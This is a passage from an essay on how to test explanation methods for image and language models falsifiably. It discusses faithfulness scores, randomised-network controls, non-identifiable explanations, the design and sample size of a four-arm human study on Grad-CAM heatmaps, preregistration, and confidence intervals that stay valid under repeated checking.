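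Klein and colleagues propose ranking the methods on every score, then reporting the average rank and how much the ranks vary. By this standard, Expected Gradients was consistently among the best for faithfulness and stability, although none of the 18 earlier comparisons they reviewed had included it. Unlike Hooker and colleagues, they found no substantial gain in faithfulness from variants of SmoothGrad.

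Reporting the spread is clearly better than reporting only an average. But an average rank weights every score equally, and most of the 11 faithfulness scores are computed by altering the image and measuring the effect on the model's output. If the unfamiliar images this produces distort all of these scores in the same way, adding more of them will make the result look more certain without making it more accurate. Klein and colleagues found a similar shared flaw in their three complexity scores, which agreed almost perfectly. Because all three treat each pixel separately, they rated Grad-CAM's smooth blobs as more complex than specks scattered over the image, while people would probably judge the specks more complex.

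The rankings in that study mostly held from one network to another. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) found less agreement in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, which tested 13 methods on eight networks with 1,000 ImageNet pictures. They ranked the methods on each network by the pointing game, which measures how often a method's brightest point falls inside a box around the object. The average correlation between rankings was 0.35, where 1 would mean that the ranking never changed. Grad-CAM scored 98% with ResNet-50 but only 55% with EfficientViT-B2, a newer and more efficient kind of transformer, where a random point would have scored about 61%.

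The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Klein and colleagues tested only three networks on photographs and did not use localisation scores. They also found that the ranks of Grad-CAM and similar methods changed between networks. Some of the low correlation may also be noise. On ResNet-50, eight of the 11 usable methods scored at least 92%, so close that tiny differences can change their ranking. The networks also differed in size, from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, so Nishankar and colleagues don't claim to have isolated the effect of design.

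Changing the target also changed which method scored best. The boxes covered 59% of the picture on average, so the team also measured how much of each heatmap's brightness fell within the object's exact outline. Grad-CAM's score on a transformer called Swin-B fell from a perfect 1.00 to 0.51. VarGrad, the variant of SmoothGrad that uses the variance of the noisy maps, matched or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks.

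Faithfulness correlation, a popular score, couldn't distinguish the methods. It removes random groups of pixels and checks whether the output changes in line with the importance the method gave them. Every method's average on every network fell between −0.072 and 0.085, and a test for any difference between the methods gave a p-value of 0.57. This doesn't show that the methods are equally faithful. To save time, Nishankar and colleagues used 20 random groups per picture instead of the usual 100. They also ignored the sign of each pixel's importance, so evidence against a label counted as evidence for it. That could push the correlation towards zero for any method that distinguishes the two. A rerun with the signs restored would show how much of the failure is due to the score itself.

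*Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends using several different scores and reporting where they disagree. A disagreement can be useful if researchers trace its cause, as Tomsett and colleagues did with the edge detector. Otherwise, the conflicting scores don't help someone choose between two heatmap methods.

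## What a falsifiable test of an explanation method requires

When the scores for two heatmap methods conflict, a researcher can stop asking which method is better in general and test one claim about one of them. Such a test has five steps, best taken in this order:

1. Name the claim, the users and the task.
2. State what result would refute the claim, and the smallest effect that would matter.
3. Choose the controls.
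4. Fix the analysis before collecting data.
5. Report the uncertainty and the scope of the result.

People who propose an explanation method usually claim both that it reflects what the model learned and that it helps its users. Each claim needs its own test, because either can be true without the other. A randomisation test can check whether an explanation depends on what the model learned. Checking whether people perform better with the explanation requires a study with participants.

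### A claim that can fail

For the bird classifier, a testable claim might be that Grad-CAM heatmaps help people who know little about birds tell the classifier's correct labels from its incorrect ones. This specifies the method, the users and the task, but not the size of the benefit. A benefit of a tenth of a percentage point would make the claim true, and no affordable study could rule that out. The researcher therefore has to decide the smallest benefit that would matter. Ten points, or one more correct judgement in ten, seems reasonable for an overlay that takes time to read, though someone screening millions of photographs might care about two.

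In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify curves, each overlaid with a heatmap. Depending on the group, 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighted region covered the part of the curve that determined the AI's answer. Before collecting any data, the team chose 10 percentage points, or two more errors in 20 questions, as the smallest loss of accuracy that mattered. For each comparison, they tested whether accuracy had fallen and whether they could rule out a fall of 10 points or more.

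The groups shown heatmaps that were 100%, 85%, 70% and 55% correct had average accuracies of 69.0%, 62.5%, 54.4% and 52.5%. Going from 70% to 55% correctness made no meaningful difference, since the team could rule out a 10-point fall in accuracy. Going from 100% to 85% lowered accuracy by 6.6 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 14.8 points to a rise of 1.7, so the team called the comparison inconclusive. A team that had checked only for statistical significance might have reported that slightly wrong heatmaps do no harm.

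Setting a threshold in advance doesn't help if the result is bound to pass it. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) tested an account of how a small language model keeps track of nested brackets, setting a threshold for each of four tests, but concedes that three of them could not fail within that one model. One compared the model's weights with a description built from the same weights. Two compared the measured effects of disabling components with predictions from a method that is mathematically equivalent to the measurement. The fourth test could fail, and it did, with an error 1.74 times the permitted amount. The predictions of effects were only really tested when McCann applied them to separately trained copies of the model, where their correlation with the measured effects was between 0.52 and 0.69, far below the required 0.99.

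### Comparing the model with randomised copies

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. Parts of the salmon's brain appeared to respond to the emotional content of the pictures. The researchers had tested many locations in the brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared to respond by chance.

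*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability researchers face a similar problem. Many of their methods produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Guided Backpropagation does this, and sparse autoencoders find apparently meaningful features in random language models.

Correcting for the number of tests was enough for the salmon, but it isn't always enough for a network. A random network can pass along a lot of information from its input, so a researcher may find patterns that are real but owe nothing to training. The paper's remedy is to rerun the whole method on B randomised copies of the network and calculate

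p = (1 + number of null results at least as large as the observed one) / (B + 1).

A "result" here is a score for how well the explanation fits, such as how closely a heatmap's importance values match the effects of changing the picture. With 20 randomised copies (B = 20), p is 1/21, or about 0.048, if none scores as high as the trained network, and 2/21, or about 0.095, if one does. Twenty copies are therefore just enough for a test at the usual 5% level, provided the trained network outscores them all.

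The paper says that no dead-salmon results can remain if the copies are fully random. That is a little too strong, because a 5% test still gives a false positive about one time in 20 when there is no real effect. Testing many layers also requires more copies. The standard version of BERT, the language model in two of the paper's experiments, has 12 layers, so a Bonferroni correction would require p to be at most 0.05/12, or about 0.0042. p can't get that low with fewer than 239 copies.

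The experiments used 100 randomised copies to examine probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read some property of a text from a model's internal activity. When a probe succeeds, researchers often conclude that the model has learned to represent the property. In the first experiment, probes classified film reviews as positive or negative using BERT's activity on 1,000 sentences. Probes on every layer easily beat guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the randomised copies.

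In probes for parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the random copies, and by much less than they beat a simple baseline.

The last experiment tested whether another language model, Pythia-160m, represents where places are. Probes estimated latitude and longitude from the activity for each place name. This time the copies kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each piece of text before the layers process it, and only the later layers were random. Probes on the embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, and probes on the output of the random layers still accounted for about 38%. Probes did clearly better on the trained model's final layers than on the random ones, so the model had learned something about geography beyond what its embeddings contained.

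BERT may still contain plenty of information about sentiment. The experiment shows only that a successful probe is poor evidence that BERT learned this information in training.

The formula scores each randomised copy's explanation against that same copy, which can be a problem for heatmaps. The plain derivative measures the effect of tiny changes as correctly in a random network as in a trained one, so it could fail this test while being perfectly faithful in that narrow sense. It probably makes more sense to score every heatmap against the trained network instead. The test is then whether the real map predicts that network's behaviour better than maps made from random copies do.

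Randomising every weight in a network tests whether the explanation depends on training at all. Randomising one block of layers tests whether it depends on that block, and comparing the network with a partly trained version tests whether it depends on the later stages of training. Researchers should therefore report which version they compared the network with.

### Significant but not unique

An explanation can beat the randomised copies without being the only one that fits. The paper illustrates this with a small system in which the input X is 0 or 1, two internal parts A and B each copy X, and the output is 1 if either A or B is 1. The output therefore always equals the input.

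Suppose one researcher says the system works through A, another says it works through B, and a third says it uses both. Switching off B leaves the output unchanged, which seems to confirm the first explanation. Switching off A also leaves it unchanged, which seems to confirm the second just as well. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because A and B play identical roles. Statisticians call such a problem non-identifiable, meaning the available evidence fits more than one answer.

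A different experiment distinguishes the three explanations. If a researcher forces A to 1 while the input is 0, the output becomes 1, but the explanation based on B alone predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 refutes the explanation based on A alone in the same way, so only the third explanation remains.

The same thing could happen with the woodpecker. If the red crown and the barred back are each enough for the classifier, restoring either one to a blank picture brings back the full score. A heatmap that marks only the crown and one that marks only the back could then get equally good insertion scores, and both might easily score better than maps from random networks. The accurate conclusion would be that either feature is sufficient. In a large network, researchers often don't know which experiment would distinguish between the candidate explanations, and the paper treats this as an open problem.

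### Four groups of participants

*The Dead Salmons* excludes usability studies from its framework because they examine what people understand rather than how the system works. It also excludes exploratory work meant only to generate hypotheses. But it warns that testing usefulness without a null hypothesis can also produce spurious findings. A human study can use the randomised network as a control.

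A study of the claim about Grad-CAM could randomly assign participants to four groups. All participants would see the same photographs, half of which the classifier has mislabeled, and judge whether each label is correct.

| Arm | What participants see besides the photograph and label | What the arm controls for |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | Nothing more | What people can tell without a heatmap |
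| Control explanation | The heatmap of a different photograph | The effect of seeing any heatmap |
| Randomised model | A heatmap of the same photograph from a copy of the network with random weights | Whatever the method takes from the photograph alone |
| Real heatmap | The heatmap from the trained network | |

If the real heatmap beats no explanation but only ties with the heatmap of a different photograph, any overlay might have helped as much. If it ties with the randomised model's heatmap, people may be benefiting from outlines in the picture. This is plausible because a control heatmap drawn without using the classifier did about as well as Grad-CAM in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment. The real heatmap must beat all three controls for the study to support the claim that information from the trained network helps.

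The test needs an arm without explanations in addition to the other two controls. A heatmap from a random network might mislead people and lower their scores, which would make the real heatmap look helpful when it merely does no harm. This arm also shows how often people accept the classifier's labels without an explanation, a comparison missing from the study by Kim and colleagues.

Participants in every arm should see a few sample photographs of the predicted species, because most people can't judge whether a label like "red-bellied woodpecker" is correct without them. They should also see the classifier's confidence. Otherwise, the real heatmap might help only because its brightness reveals that confidence.

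Earlier studies have used parts of this design. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) compared how people made decisions about social security filings when they received no explanation, a "placebic" one that offers nothing useful, or one they could act on. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) also used a placebo, but its participants were two language models judging energy forecasts. Written explanations made the models more confident, and the placebo results indicated that this came from the presence of the text rather than its content.

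### How many people, and how many photographs

The number of people needed in each arm depends on how much their scores vary (the standard deviation σ) and on the smallest difference that matters (Δ):

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / Δ².

The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level in both directions. The 0.84 comes from wanting 80% power, which means an 80% chance of a significant result if the true difference is Δ. In Kim and colleagues' distinction task, it was a little over 30 points for both Grad-CAM and ProtoPNet. With σ = 30 and Δ = 10,

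n = 2 × 7.84 × 900 / 100 ≈ 141.

The four arms together would need 564 people. With only 50 per arm, the smallest difference the study could detect with 80% power would be 2.8 × 30 × √(2/50), or about 17 points. If the true benefit were 10 points, this smaller study would miss it about three times out of five.

With 141 people per arm, the 95% confidence interval still extends about 7 points on either side of the observed difference. A difference below 3 points would refute the claim that the heatmap helps by at least 10 points, because the interval would exclude a benefit of 10. A difference between 3 and 7 would be inconclusive. A difference above 7 would show that the heatmap helps, but only one above 17 would show that it helps by at least 10. Establishing that would take a much bigger study if the true benefit is expected to be close to 10.

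Researchers also have to guess the standard deviation beforehand. Baer and colleagues assumed 17.3 points, but it was 23.7 in the group with fully correct heatmaps, because some people did very well and others stayed near chance. The larger spread probably contributed to the inconclusive comparison between 100% and 85%. A pilot study would give a better estimate.

Asking each person more questions can be cheaper than recruiting more people. If scores average 60% and each person answers only five questions, luck alone produces a standard deviation of about 22 points in the scores. By a rough calculation, going from five photographs per person to 20 would lower the total standard deviation from 30 points to about 23, and the number of people needed per arm from 141 to about 85.

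Adding participants can't make up for having too few photographs. Suppose the benefit of the heatmap varies between photographs with a standard deviation of 20 points. With ten photographs, the average benefit has a standard error of at least 20/√10, or 6.3 points, even if thousands of people take part. With 60 photographs, the minimum falls to 2.6 points. The researchers should therefore draw a large random sample of photographs, and use every photograph in all four arms so that no arm gets an easier set.

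The analysis also has to allow for people answering several questions and for many people seeing the same photograph. A mixed-effects model does this by estimating a separate adjustment for each person and each photograph:

log(P / (1 − P)) = effect of the arm + adjustment for the person + adjustment for the photograph,

where P is the probability of a correct answer. Lukassen and colleagues used a model of this kind, with an adjustment for each of their 60 forecasts. They also checked a version in which the effect of an explanation could differ from one forecast to another. The bird study needs that version too, or its confidence interval will be too narrow for any claim about new photographs.

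### Fixing the analysis in advance

Preregistration means publishing a dated plan before collecting data. For the bird study, the plan would state the claim, the 10-point threshold, the number of people, the rules for excluding anyone, and the exact comparison that decides the outcome. It would also specify the colour scale of the heatmaps and how the researchers will choose photographs.

The aim is to limit researcher degrees of freedom, a term *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* borrows from psychology for choices such as whether to collect more data, drop some observations or combine conditions. Each choice may be defensible, but a researcher who makes them after seeing the results can usually find a combination that looks good. Researchers can still report analyses that weren't in the plan if they label them as exploratory. Baer and colleagues did this with their finding that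 some people predicted the AI's answers well but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI used.

Three of the comparisons between arms involve the real heatmap. If the researchers would claim success when the real heatmap does better in any one of them, they have to correct for multiple comparisons. Lukassen and colleagues used Holm's correction, which is less strict than Bonferroni's. The smallest p-value must be below 0.05/3, the next below 0.05/2 and the largest below 0.05, and the procedure stops at the first failure. With p-values of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.04, only the first comparison would count as significant, because 0.03 is above 0.05/2.

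No correction for multiple comparisons is needed if the plan requires the real heatmap to beat all three controls for the claim to succeed, since beating all three by luck is less likely than beating one. Under this stricter rule, however, the chance of passing with 141 people per arm will be below 80%, even if the true benefit over each control is 10 points.

A plan should also define what would count as finding no effect. In one of Lukassen and colleagues' tasks, language models judged how far off a forecast was. They were right 39.2% of the time with a written explanation and 41.7% with the same figures but no explanation, a difference that was not significant. The team treated effects of up to roughly five points either way as practically zero, and required 95% of the probability to fall in that range before concluding there was no effect. When they compared the explanation with a bare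 baseline, only 34.8% of the probability fell in that range. They write in their summary that explanations "do not improve task accuracy" on any of the five tasks, but for this task the data are also compatible with a modest improvement.

### Checking results as they arrive

Researchers often check their results while an experiment is running and stop when the evidence seems strong enough. This makes an ordinary significance test more likely to report an effect that isn't there. If there is no real effect and they check at five evenly spaced points, stopping at the first p-value below 0.05, the chance of a false finding is about 14% instead of 5%.

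*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) proposes a method for experiments that alter the inside of a network. The researcher first states which inputs and alterations the claim covers and how each trial will be scored from 0 to 1. The method then calculates a confidence interval for the average score that remains valid however often anyone checks the results.

The simplest version starts from a standard interval for a fixed number of trials n, which extends on either side of the average by

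√(ln(2/δ) / 2n),

where δ is the permitted error rate, such as 0.05. To allow for repeated looks, Asiaee replaces δ with δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²). These smaller error rates add up to δ over all possible values of n, so the chance that the interval is *ever* wrong stays below 5%. The price is a wider interval. After 1,000 trials, it extends 9.5 points on either side instead of 4.3.

A second version is often much narrower. It is based on an imaginary gambler who bets against each possible value of the average. If a value is correct, the game is fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20. The method therefore rules out any value against which the gambler has multiplied the stake by 20. When the scores vary little, it rules out wrong values quickly.

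Asiaee tested both versions on GPT-2 Small, an early language model, using prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Earlier research had identified a set of attention heads, components that move information between words, that produce the answer "Mary". The experiment damaged the prompt, restored the activity of only those heads, and measured how much of the original behaviour returned. With the full set of 13 heads, an estimated 97.2% returned. The betting version needed 102 trials to establish that the true figure was at least 90%, and the simple version needed 1,875.

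A certified high score doesn't identify a unique explanation. Sets of 3, 7, 9, 11 and 13 heads all passed a 95% threshold, so we can't tell from the score alone which of them is the mechanism. Asiaee acknowledges that the method makes estimates reliable but doesn't show that they measure the right thing.

The result also depends on which alterations the claim covers. In another experiment, Asiaee halved the number of units in one layer of a digit classifier and tested whether the smaller networks still behaved like the original when some of the remaining units' values were replaced with those from a second image. The best of the smaller networks agreed with the original 99.0% of the time when a tenth of the values were replaced on average, but only 68.9% of the time when half were replaced. Reporting the first figure without saying how many values were replaced would be badly misleading.

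The same mathematics could apply to scores from people, but the simple version would help little in the bird study. With 141 people in an arm, the interval for their average score would extend about 22 points on either side, compared with 5 for an ordinary interval. It is more practical to fix the number of participants in advance and not look at the results until everyone has finished.

### The 2026 checklist

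Moshkovitz and colleagues end their paper with a five-point checklist for research on explanations. It asks whether the researchers have

- defined their goal precisely, for a stated use and audience
- made a claim that some experiment could refute
- tested faithfulness in a way that fits the goal
- described a concrete real-world application
- evaluated the method with people in its intended setting.

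They think earlier research shows that each of the five points is achievable, though perhaps no single paper satisfies them all. Their good example of a precise goal is counterfactual explanations meant to find the smallest feasible change. Their bad example is a method meant to provide "human-understandable concepts" with no definition of a concept.

The checklist includes much of what is in the five steps but little about how to run the experiment. It doesn't require a team to specify the smallest meaningful effect, include a control explanation, calculate the sample size or preregister the analysis. A team could satisfy all five points with ten participants, no control group and a result that could easily be due to chance.

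The checklist is stricter in one respect, because it requires a test in the intended setting. If the heatmaps are for ornithologists who check survey data, a study of lay people recruited online doesn't meet the last point. When such a test is impossible, Moshkovitz and colleagues allow an automatic score instead, but only if someone has validated it for the task. The four-arm study could help validate such a score. Researchers can use the checklist to decide which experiment is worth running, then follow the five steps to make its result believable.

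### Too costly, or too narrow

Expense is a weak objection to the randomisation test. *The Dead Salmons* points out that researchers don't have to retrain anything, and that some kinds of randomised copy take at most one extra run of the network. Running this test first can also save money, because there is little point in recruiting people to evaluate heatmaps that don't depend on the network.

The human study is more expensive but still feasible. Baer and colleagues paid £3 per person for a task that typically took about 12 minutes. At that rate, 564 participants would cost £1,692 before the recruitment platform's fees. Many teams would also need a collaborator who knows how to run experiments with people.

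Few teams could recruit 564 dermatologists, but they would need far fewer if each doctor worked both with and without the heatmap. If the doctors' scores in the two conditions have a correlation of 0.5, detecting a 10-point difference takes about 71 doctors, compared with 282 split between two groups. The researchers would have to use different images in the two conditions and vary the order, so that improvement from practice isn't mistaken for a benefit of the heatmap. They might also have to test only one well-chosen control, such as the heatmap from a randomised model, and leave the others to a study with lay participants.

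The objection that such tests are too narrow is harder to answer. A radiologist can learn almost nothing from a positive result for Grad-CAM that was obtained with one bird classifier and lay participants, and nobody can repeat the study for every network and every kind of user. But a vague test only obscures how far its result applies, without giving broader knowledge. Several narrow studies that share a design can show where a benefit holds, which is how medical researchers learn that a drug works in adults but not in children.

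Researchers can also match the test to the claim. The randomisation test, which needs no participants, is enough to test whether a heatmap depends on the trained weights, but the larger claim that the heatmap helps doctors catch a classifier's mistakes needs evidence from participants. A team that can't gather that evidence can still publish the method and describe its usefulness as a hypothesis.
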